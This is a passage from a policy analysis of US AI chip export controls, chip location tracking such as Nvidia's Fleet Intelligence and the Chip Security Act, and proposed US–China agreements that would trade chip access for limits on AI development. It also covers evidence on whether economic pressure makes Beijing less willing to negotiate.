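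On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers, whose code anyone can read, collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also check cryptographically that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or how it will confirm locations during audits.

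The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment after delivery. A hundred thousand chips is less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

### Where the records would help and where they stop

Set against the inspector's four questions, the export-control records look like this:

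| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Buyers, types and numbers of chips approved for sale | Smuggled chips, chips made in China, and whether an approved sale took place |
| Customer checks | Who owns the companies that buy or rent chips | Most of what those companies compute |
| Data-centre reports | Chips sent to certain countries, and large rentals to Chinese firms | Data centres in China and the United States |
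| Diversion cases | Routes, middlemen and some quantities | Smuggling that nobody detected |
| Chip Security Act | Whether exported chips have gone where they should not | What the chips compute, and chips in the United States |
| Equipment licences | Some of the machines in Chinese factories | How many chips those factories make |

The largest gaps are geographical. A US–China agreement would mainly have to check the United States and China, which Epoch AI estimates hold about 82 per cent of the compute sold since 2022. The Act would track only chips exported to the rest of the world, which has about 18 per cent, and any that Washington licenses for sale to China. Most of the chips already in the rest of the world would not carry the new mechanisms.

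That 18 per cent still matters because a ban on large training runs would achieve little if Chinese developers could do the banned work in Malaysia. Estimates of how much compute they rent abroad differ by a factor of more than ten. The due-diligence duties in the November rule should narrow that range if companies comply. Under a treaty, inspectors could use the same information about who rents from whom, although Beijing would want to know about American customers too.

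The controls provide only indirect evidence about chips made in China. Officials who know which machines SMIC has can estimate the most it could produce. The MATCH Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, might improve the estimate a little, because an application to service a restricted machine would presumably identify the machine. But actual output can be far lower than the maximum. While Huawei is short of memory, an estimate based only on SMIC's machines could overstate the number of finished AI chips by a factor of ten.

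China would get almost nothing from these records. The export controls do not require American companies to open their data centres to foreign inspectors, or even to tell the US government what they are training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did require reports on the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari adds that the US order and the EU's AI law both relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

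Reciprocal inspection would be a larger change for the United States than for China because the United States has about seven times as many chips to inspect. Four years of learning to monitor Chinese buyers does not in itself make the US government more willing to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI's buildings.

### The case that a partial overlap is still worth having

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that a treaty would be harder to build from nothing. They can point first to working hardware. Tracking systems improve when people try to beat them, and smugglers will test these systems long before a treaty depends on them. The Act's regular reports on the cost of defeating a mechanism would help treaty designers decide how far to trust it. Scher and Thiergart stress that several tools need years of development and that some work must begin early. Private companies have little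 reason to fund that work unless a law requires it.

A second benefit is that the controls train people a treaty inspectorate could hire. Officials who have traced chips through Megaspeed's contracts know what false paperwork looks like. However, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress's budget office, the CBO, estimates that BIS would need only about ten more full-time staff to run the Act, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. That might pay for the core of an inspectorate, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, employs several hundred people on that work.

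The third is a baseline count. If Commerce chose to keep the optional record, it would know the location and user of each new chip sold abroad from about 2028. When China declared its stock, Washington could compare the declaration with its records of licensed sales and known diversions and ask about any missing chips. The comparison would work only for American chips, and less well for older ones. Most of the American chips that Chinese companies have been able to buy legally since 2023 are from the Hopper generation. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper chips, but TecnoAndroid's account mentions the cryptographic check only for the two newer generations.

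Scher and Thiergart add that tracking chips is politically easier if they are concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments have to take part, and that export controls help to concentrate them. If dozens of other governments had large stocks of advanced chips, Washington and Beijing would need all of them to join an inspection system, or either side could cheat in the countries that stayed out.

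These benefits are real, and the hardware is probably the most valuable because it takes longest to develop. But the Act calls for tools for locating chips, while the hardest thing to verify under a treaty is what the chips are doing. Secure metering would also need hardware changes, and the Act's drafters declined to direct Commerce to require any. The Act could lead to better location checks by 2030 without bringing metering any closer.

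### The case that one-sided tracking does harm

In the worst case for this argument, American tracking makes Chinese officials distrust any chip that reports on itself. They began to express that distrust before there was any tracking law.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Huizenga and Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act eleven weeks earlier. The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door.

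Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would let someone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer published a longer denial on the company's blog and argued against building kill switches or back doors into chips, because hackers and hostile governments would find them. In mid-August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The devices were not in the chips themselves, but the report must have made Chinese officials more suspicious.

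The regulator may have had other motives. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about the main foreign rival serves that purpose whether or not anyone believes it. Chinese officials might also have made the same complaint about a tracking proposal from a neutral body. But the accusation drew on a real proposal by members of Congress, and it will be easier to repeat if the proposal becomes law. The Act states that it does not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not prohibit them, and a Chinese official looking for reassurance would probably want a prohibition.

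Fleet Intelligence raises the same problem. Customers install it knowingly and can read its code, so it is not a back door, but it sends data about their chips to an American company that has promised to help the US government with audits. Some American critics think location checks would also make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the Act could weaken the security of the systems the chips run, including in allied countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that timed messages protect privacy and give no government a means of surveillance. That plausibly describes the method, which can reveal only a chip's rough distance from a landmark, but whether Beijing believes it will depend more on who runs the landmarks and keeps the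 records.

Technology developed to enforce the controls could become somewhat more acceptable if both governments could examine the design, each ran its own landmarks, and treaty inspectors could not pass their data to export-control officials. Ansari describes proposals to build security processors from open designs that anyone can inspect. Keeping the data separate would be harder because, as Pauly describes, BIS could hardly disregard what it had learned from China's declarations. The two governments might need an amnesty for chips already in China, which American enforcement officials would dislike.

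### Chips that American tools cannot track

Even a mechanism that Beijing trusted would not work on chips that lack it, and American licences, customer checks and tracking signals do not cover Huawei's chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute Huawei adds this year will equal nearly three quarters of all the compute Chinese companies had made at home or imported legally by the end of 2025.

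The Townhall column, by a former congressman who opposes the three bills, cites a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and marketing them as free of US restrictions. The former congressman voted for the measure and now thinks it gave competitors a reason to avoid American technology.

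The US ban on selling advanced chips to China, and Beijing's discouragement of buying the weaker ones, have done far more to move Chinese buyers to Huawei than any tracking requirement could. Buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf still have a choice, and some may prefer chips without tracking. Huawei has few chips to sell them now because it is short of memory, but that shortage should ease after 2028.

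The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite. It reasons that if BIS can confirm where chips are, it can safely approve more exports, and more of the world will use American chips whose location can be verified. The June text partly supports this, because it asks Commerce to recommend looser controls for countries whose chips have location-verification mechanisms. If that worked, American-designed tools could cover most of the chips outside China for years.

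Inside China, the inspector would have to build a new registry of Chinese chips, starting with production records from SMIC and from CXMT, which makes the memory. Huawei would have to build any on-chip mechanism itself. American officials would then have the same question for Huawei that the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia, and they would need better evidence than the manufacturer's word.

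## Proposals that tie chip access to an agreement

Beijing would have little reason to open SMIC's production records to inspectors unless it knew what it would get in return. A government can keep export controls in place whatever its rival does, or it can state the terms on which it will lift them. The UN sanctions on Iran came with such terms. Scher and colleagues note that most of these sanctions ended after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

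In the worked example, if China sees no extra danger in racing, it gains nothing from a deal that freezes the American lead, so the terms would have to include some relief.

### What the present controls ask of China

BIS's rules appear to contain no AI-safety condition that China could meet to have them lifted. When officials review a licence application, they look at the chip, the buyer and the likely use. The H200 rules set conditions, such as screening remote users, but these apply to the Chinese company that buys the chips. Even a strict Chinese AI safety law would therefore probably not help Tencent's application.

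The AI Diffusion Rule didn't offer China a way to get the restrictions lifted either. It excluded China because the country is under a US arms embargo, which dates from the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and is unrelated to AI.

US officials have called the controls non-negotiable, or have eased them in exchange for revenue and minerals. None seems to have publicly named limits on AI as a condition for easing them, but several outside proposals do set conditions.

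### Chips in return for safety rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, modelled his "Secure Chips Agreement" on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, countries may export nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield would apply the same rule to advanced chips. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips, so he thinks only these five need to take an active part.

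Those countries would sell advanced chips to any state that regulates its most powerful AI models, tracks its chips and satisfies a new International AI Agency. A state that refused could not import them in large numbers, but the members could reconsider if it later complied. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer that loses its supply soon falls behind.

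He argues that his plan would be less hostile to China than the present controls, because it would at least give China a way to get chips. But he thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general rivalry, Chinese anger at the controls and American fear of espionage. China would then have to satisfy inspectors from an agency it could not join. The IAEA's inspections of nuclear plants in Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT, are a precedent, but Beijing would hardly accept a status modelled on Taiwan's.

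Belfield also built on the American reporting rules for large training runs, which he expected to become stricter. President Trump has since revoked them, so the United States might now fail the test it would set for others.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, makes a similar offer and adds payments. His title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

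- to regulate AI models that are dangerous enough to threaten global security
- to share the benefits of AI, for example through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash
- to keep chips, and perhaps large amounts of cloud computing, from non-members that would undercut the other two commitments

A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose both chips and software. O'Keefe warns that generous sharing could backfire if a state collected chips and model weights and then left. He also thinks the plan works best if private companies build the most advanced models and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may instead regulate their national champions leniently or build such models themselves.

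O'Keefe leaves open whether China would be a member. He notes that if China built its own chip industry, Chips for Peace would be much weaker unless China joined. So the case for admitting China would get stronger as American leverage shrank, and Beijing could expect better terms by waiting. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output, it would have to wait until the 2030s.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

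The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes the opposite, that no agreement can work without China. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff.

Both countries would have to accept the same limits. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any above 10²². American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve such a run in writing, at the site, so a Chinese official could stop a training run in California. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and better AI chips.

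In return, members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval. Sales to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. Outsiders that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, cyber-attacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on their data centres.

China would have a veto, but it would not be fully equal to the United States. The presumption of approval covers chips but not chipmaking equipment, which a country could use to make chips for years after leaving the treaty. Each sale of equipment would need the consent of both governments, so Washington could keep blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China without breaking the treaty. The research limits would also make it harder for China to develop its own machines. China would gain access to Nvidia's chips but would have to stay dependent on them. This dependence might matter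 less to Beijing if neither country could use its chips for large training runs.

Enforcement looks weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors would still monitor declared facilities, and each government would keep its own intelligence services, but surprise visits would help most with hidden data centres. The draft's remaining means of enforcement is force. Members would promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but two nuclear powers might not believe that promise.

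A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues have good reason to demand this, because 100,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. But a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to hand over its chipmaking machines first. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea withdrew from the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

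They also acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They sketch stages leading up to the treaty, beginning with declarations and exchanges of information, but don't mention easing US chip sales to China in any of the early ones. Beijing would have to disclose the location and capacity of its data centres well before it received any chips.

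### Selling chips at a fixed ratio

AI Frontiers offers a plan for an administration that has already decided to sell China some chips. American companies could sell China only chips about as good as the best it makes in commercial quantities. The H200 would not qualify, because it has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. The plan would also limit the number of chips sold so that the United States would have about eight or nine times as much compute as China.

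If the ratio of American to Chinese compute is now 10 to 1, a limit of 9 to 1 would let China's compute grow by about 11 per cent relative to America's, and a limit of 8 to 1 by 25 per cent. John Moolenaar of the House committee on China has proposed a stricter version, in which sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it rose again.

The main practical problem is measuring the ratio. With a limit of 9 to 1, the low end of AI Frontiers' estimate (9 to 1) would allow no sales, while the high end (12 to 1) would allow sales equal to a third of China's present stock. A mistake would also have lasting effects, because chips already sold would stay in use for years after officials corrected the estimate.

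This plan requires nothing of Beijing. China could double its spending on military AI or stop all large training runs, and its quota would stay the same unless the compute totals changed. If Beijing refused to let companies buy the chips, as it has mostly done with the H200, nothing further would happen. The quota would shrink as China made more chips of its own. The AI Frontiers plan is meant to balance American sales against American security, which it would do without an agreement. Washington could, however, gain leverage by offering China a better ratio in exchange for limits on AI.

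### Offering terms before imposing controls

One critic of the controls thinks Washington should first have offered China an international framework for regulating AI, and restricted chips only if China refused. It should have announced this link openly, just as Western governments tied their sanctions on Russia to its war in Ukraine. Chinese leaders would then have known why they were losing the chips and how to get them back.

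This order would make the purpose of the controls much clearer, but a country that expects controls can stockpile during negotiations, much as Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory. An offer would need a short deadline, and Washington might have to restrict sales temporarily while China considered it. Chips become less useful as they age, as Belfield points out, but DeepSeek's use of older Nvidia chips suggests that this would reduce the benefit of stockpiling without eliminating it.

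Defenders of the controls also object that nobody can count on Washington to carry out the steps of a plan in order. Officials may loosen the controls at an advocate's urging and then never make the offer. If no agreement follows, the United States has lost part of its lead, which some defenders hope American developers would use to spend more time on safety. The critic replies that imposing controls without offering terms may spoil later talks. When American leaders have no interest in an agreement, the critic would rather prepare for one and wait than try to cripple Chinese AI, but is far from certain about this.

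The controls have been in force since 2022, so Washington can no longer follow this order from the start. It could still keep them and announce what would end them, without releasing any chips until China accepted. It would have to specify which limits China must accept, who would judge compliance and which chips China would get in return. It would also have to address BIS's military reasons for the controls, perhaps by separating the restrictions it would keep regardless from those it would trade. Chinese leaders might doubt terms announced four years after the controls began, but they would have a specific offer to accept or reject.

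### Equal status, reversible relief and American limits

| Design | Does China get equal status? | Can Washington reverse the relief if China cheats? | Does the United States accept limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Unlikely, since US allies would probably run the agency | Partly, by stopping new sales | Safety rules at home, but no ceiling on training |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Undecided | Partly, by expelling China | Safety rules, and a duty to share benefits |
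| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes in votes, less so in chipmaking equipment | On paper, but China could veto the council's penalties | Yes, the same as China's |
| AI Frontiers' fixed ratio | No | Partly, by stopping new sales, though the plan has no rules to break | None |
| Terms first, controls on refusal | Depends on the framework | Partly, by imposing the controls | Depends on the framework |

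If the critics are right that Beijing will sign only an equal deal, the two plans for a US-led club would probably fail. In exchange for chips, China might still accept safety rules that it wanted anyway. Neither plan requires China to train smaller models than American companies do, so it would give up less by joining than by agreeing to a pause. But the United States would give up part of its lead in exchange for Chinese regulation that it would find hard to verify, and Chinese developers would compete using better chips.

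The draft treaty gives both countries equal status, which makes the relief harder to reverse. Washington can punish cheating most easily if it alone controls the supply of chips, but Beijing wants to end its dependence on that supply. Scher and colleagues suggest ways to share control, though their draft doesn't include them. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its data centres, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Both countries would then be equally exposed. The hardware would have to be much more secure than anything available today, and the dispute over the H20 suggests that Beijing would distrust an American-designed shutdown feature.

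Selling the chips in stages would be simpler. Suppose the ratio of American to Chinese compute started at 9 to 1, and Washington agreed to sell enough chips to bring it to 6 to 1 once China had admitted inspectors and stopped its largest training runs. China's compute would grow by half. If China then cheated, Washington couldn't take the chips back, but it could stop selling more. If American compute doubled every nine months, as global sales of AI computing power do, and China's stood still, the ratio would return to 9 to 1 in a little over five months. Chinese chip production would lengthen that time, increasingly so after 2028. The calculation also assumes that the United States keeps building at full speed, which a treaty capping chip production in both countries would prevent.

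## Whether pressure hardens Chinese opposition

All of these plans need a Chinese government that will still consider an American proposal after four years of chip controls. Critics think the controls have made that less likely, for three separate reasons:

1. Chinese leaders now suspect that any American proposal to limit AI is another way of holding China back.
2. The controls strengthened officials in Beijing who wanted China to make its own chips, so China may soon have little use for the relief Washington could offer.
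3. When the two governments meet to discuss AI safety, China uses the meeting to argue about chips.

Any of these could be true without the others. China could make its own chips and still trust an American offer, for example.

### How often economic pressure works

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, compiled the best-known count of economic sanctions, with 174 cases. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, later extended it to 224 episodes over a century and found success in about a third. He counts an episode as a success if the country imposing sanctions got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially. The rate is lower for episodes that look more like the dispute with China:

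| Sanctions episodes | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All | about a third |
| Relations were already hostile | 18% |
| The target was an autocracy | 27% |
| The United States acted alone, 1970–2014 | 20% (11 of 54) |
| The aim was to weaken the target's military, 1970–2014 | 30% (7 of 23) |

According to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), conventional trade and financial sanctions change the target's behaviour about 40 per cent of the time, but sanctions on particular goods or sectors do so only about 20 per cent of the time.

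The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these rates were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he rechecked an earlier edition of Hufbauer's data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. He found that military force had settled the dispute in 18 of the other 35, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concessions demanded. He thought six were not economic sanctions and three were impossible to judge.

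Pape gives three reasons why governments hold out under pressure. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, a capable state can find substitutes for what it has lost, and rulers can shift the hardship onto people with little power. The first two apply especially to China, which has a strong nationalist tradition and a very capable state.

These counts may understate the power of pressure because they mostly record imposed sanctions, not threats. A country that expects to give in has reason to do so as soon as it is threatened, so the countries that end up sanctioned are mostly the stubborn ones. Hufbauer notes that threats alone persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s and reversed a coup in Paraguay in 1996. But South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, and China does not.

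Researchers also disagree about what makes sanctions work. According to the political scientist Navin Bapat, some think the total cost to the target matters most, and others think the cost has to fall on the right people. Chip controls target the right people better than most trade sanctions do, because they hurt an industry that Chinese leaders care about and barely affect ordinary households.

### How far chip controls resemble sanctions

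Pape probably wouldn't have counted the chip controls as sanctions, a word he reserves for measures that damage a country's economy to make its government change a policy. He uses "strategic embargo" for denying an adversary specific goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military. A strategic embargo can succeed without changing anyone's mind, and the large American lead in compute suggests that this one has partly succeeded.

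The leverage argument depends on an embargo also working as a sanction. Pape allows for something close to this, saying that economic warfare, the broader category, can coerce a country by convincing it that some of its goals are out of reach. McGuire hopes that a two-year lead would have this effect on Beijing.

A mutual restraint deal would also require less of China than most sanctions require of their targets, since the United States would accept limits too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an undergraduate's prize essay, applies three conditions that William Norris, an expert on economic statecraft, sets for successful economic pressure. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay concludes that American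 pressure on China met none of them. It is most convincing on the third, because the controls implicitly required China to accept American dominance indefinitely, which is a larger demand than an equal limit on AI.

Hufbauer found that sanctions work better when a government imposes them all at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to rally its public. The United States instead tightened its chip controls in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026, and loosened some of them in between.

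But these success rates do not show that pressure makes governments more stubborn. If sanctions fail four times out of five, many of the targets may have been governments that would have refused anyway. To support the critics, researchers would have to show that pressured governments concede less often than similar unpressured ones, and a list of sanctions cases includes only pressured governments.

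### Whether the controls drove China to make its own chips

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had backfired by making Beijing push harder for self-sufficiency. In The Star's *The China trade deal can't go soft on chips*, the historian Hal Brands replied that Xi Jinping's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, predated any serious American controls by years. He thinks a Leninist party would seek technological primacy without prompting from Washington.

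The dates support Brands on China's ambitions. In 2014 Beijing set up a national chip investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, announced the following year, aimed for China to supply 70 per cent of its own core components and materials by 2025.

It is less clear whether American pressure led China to spend more on chips. The second round of China's state chip fund raised about 204 billion yuan in October 2019, five months after Washington blacklisted Huawei, and was 47 per cent larger than the first. The third raised 344 billion yuan in May 2024, after two sets of chip controls, and was 69 per cent larger than the second. The controls may explain some of the faster growth, but three rounds are too few to tell, and both increases followed American measures, so neither shows how much the fund would have grown without them.

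The controls probably changed what Chinese companies bought more than they changed state funding for chipmaking. Until 2022 a Chinese company could ignore its government's plans and order Nvidia's best chips, which were better than anything made in China. Washington then blocked those sales, which brought Huawei customers that state funding alone had not.

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales offers a rough test. If American controls were the main reason Beijing sought self-reliance, it should have relaxed when Washington did. But that month, *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) found that China's chip industry was still hurrying to escape its dependence on Western technology. Chinese officials also began to require companies building new chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's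 approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. Their long-term goal is 100 per cent. Beijing also bars foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money, and technological self-reliance remains central to its new five-year plan.

The controls sped up China's push to make its own chips, as critics argue, and easing them has not slowed it. But defenders are right that China wanted its own chips anyway, and that selling it more American ones now would probably not change its plans. Beijing also seems to value American chips less than it did, which is a bigger problem for using the controls as leverage.

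### Why Beijing turned down the H200

By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for more than $54 billion, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). That month Chinese officials told them to stop buying, and considered requiring anyone who bought an H200 to buy some Chinese chips too. The officials then said that companies could buy H200s only when "necessary", The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reported. They gave university research labs as an example but didn't define the word.

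Beijing loosened its rules slightly in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that analysts saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal. In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence probably covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. If so, the November rule on remote access may restrict the arrangement that Beijing had allowed.

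By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Together, the chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the processing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes this year.

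Nvidia's licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That would buy about 90,000 H200s at the roughly $27,000 a chip implied by the January orders. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China without explaining why.

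Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Beijing's calm about the controls to growing confidence in those chips. They disagree about how good Chinese chips are, but both describe a government that has decided to depend on them.

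Chinese companies still want American chips, and their H200 orders are small because the government limits them. In late October, a server with eight of these Nvidia chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, CNA reported. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. Even a university with close military ties bought two H200s in October, for its management school, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

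Beijing may also be bargaining. Some observers quoted by BGR thought officials left the January guidance vague to keep their options open in trade talks. When a reporter asked on 23 November whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

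A government that turns down 600,000 chips is unlikely to give up much of its AI programme to get more of the same kind. It might give up more for Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed it to buy. It might also value relief on chipmaking equipment, because better machines would help China make its own chips instead of making it more dependent on American ones. But Washington couldn't take the machines back if China cheated.

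### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have complained about the controls in similar terms all year. In June the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). On 12 November, asked by a reporter about the university's purchases, the foreign ministry objected to Washington overstretching the idea of national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). Five days later it called the remote-access rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

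*Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, so it reflects what Beijing wants people to hear but is a poor guide to what its leaders think. The ministries use stock phrases, so their wording can't show whether resentment is rising. The commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures in November was more informative. In the same statement, the ministry asked for consultation and did not mention the talks on AI.

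Chen Hong, who directs an institute of country and region studies at East China Normal University, told the newspaper that domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments were driving American policy. He thought the Commerce Department had rushed out the rule to show its critics that it was not going soft on China. If Chinese leaders also attribute the controls to domestic politics rather than hostility, they may conclude that concessions on AI would not bring lasting relief, because the next fight in Washington would produce new controls whatever China did.

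Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told The Korea Times in September that Chinese officials see any new control as a breach of the Busan truce. He expected them to retaliate by widening their own controls on rare earths and related production equipment. After the November rule, China instead extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

### The argument that trust is scarcer than leverage

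Triolo made a broader case against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025. He argued that American policy had blocked progress on international AI safety rules and would keep doing so, because no rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies. He and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had also studied the US–China AI race and concluded that neither country could win it and that many had already lost out because of it.

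Triolo thinks the greatest danger comes from the American belief that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders come to share this belief and think American companies are close, he argues, they might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. In the worked example, a larger American lead worsens China's outside option of racing. But the example leaves out China's third option, using force to stop the race, which could make maximum pressure much more dangerous than it appears in the example.

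Triolo's prediction about safety talks looks too strong. In 2026 the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents. On 20 November, four days after the remote-access rule, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these steps limits how powerful either country's AI can become, so Triolo could still be right about agreements that would, which matter most.

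Another critic argues that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that only trust is scarce. The United States already has plenty of leverage from its general power, so further pressure adds little, while every hostile measure reduces Chinese trust. The critic also thinks the controls damaged a useful norm, under which governments usually reserve trade restrictions this severe for outcasts, such as countries that have invaded a neighbour. If a country can face these restrictions without doing anything comparable, it has less to lose by becoming an outcast.

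The worked example can show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose Beijing believes that racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. An equal deal is worth 42.5 to China if Washington keeps its word. If Washington breaks its word after China has slowed down, China cannot win and still faces the danger, an outcome worth −20. The table shows how sure Beijing must be that Washington will keep its word before Beijing would sign an equal deal.

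| US chance of winning | Trust needed if Beijing sees a 20% danger | Trust needed if Beijing sees no extra danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 51% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 60% |

If the controls raise the American chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, they lower the trust Beijing needs in Washington by 38 points, or by 60 if Beijing sees no extra danger. They help unless they cut Beijing's confidence by more than that, and its confidence was probably never high enough to fall so far. But if the United States would have had a 0.6 chance without the controls, as the critic's view implies, they lower the trust needed by only 13 or 20 points, and a smaller loss of confidence would cancel the benefit. The critic's argument is therefore strongest if the United States would have had a large lead anyway.

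### Whether the damage is already done

Defenders reply that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, so easing them now would win back little trust. One of them, who works on export-control policy, adds that countries often refuse to sell each other fighter jets, nuclear technology and rocket parts without treating each other as outcasts.

The critic accepts that Washington can't win back all the trust it lost, but thinks it could win back some. When Trump partly reversed his tariffs in 2025, share prices partly recovered, although investors knew he might change his mind again. China and the United States fought in Korea in the 1950s, but Congress voted for permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000. The critic also thinks AI chips are closer to steel or oil than to fighter jets, because most of their uses are civilian, and countries generally treat an oil embargo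 as a hostile act.

Recent events support parts of both positions. Washington eased the H200 rules in December 2025, and Beijing blocked most of the sales and kept complaining, which fits the defenders' view that easing achieves little. But Washington also asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue, said publicly that it was withholding better chips, and faced a Congress that wanted to reverse the decision. Chinese leaders had little reason to see the easing as a friendly gesture, so it was a poor test of whether a real one would work.

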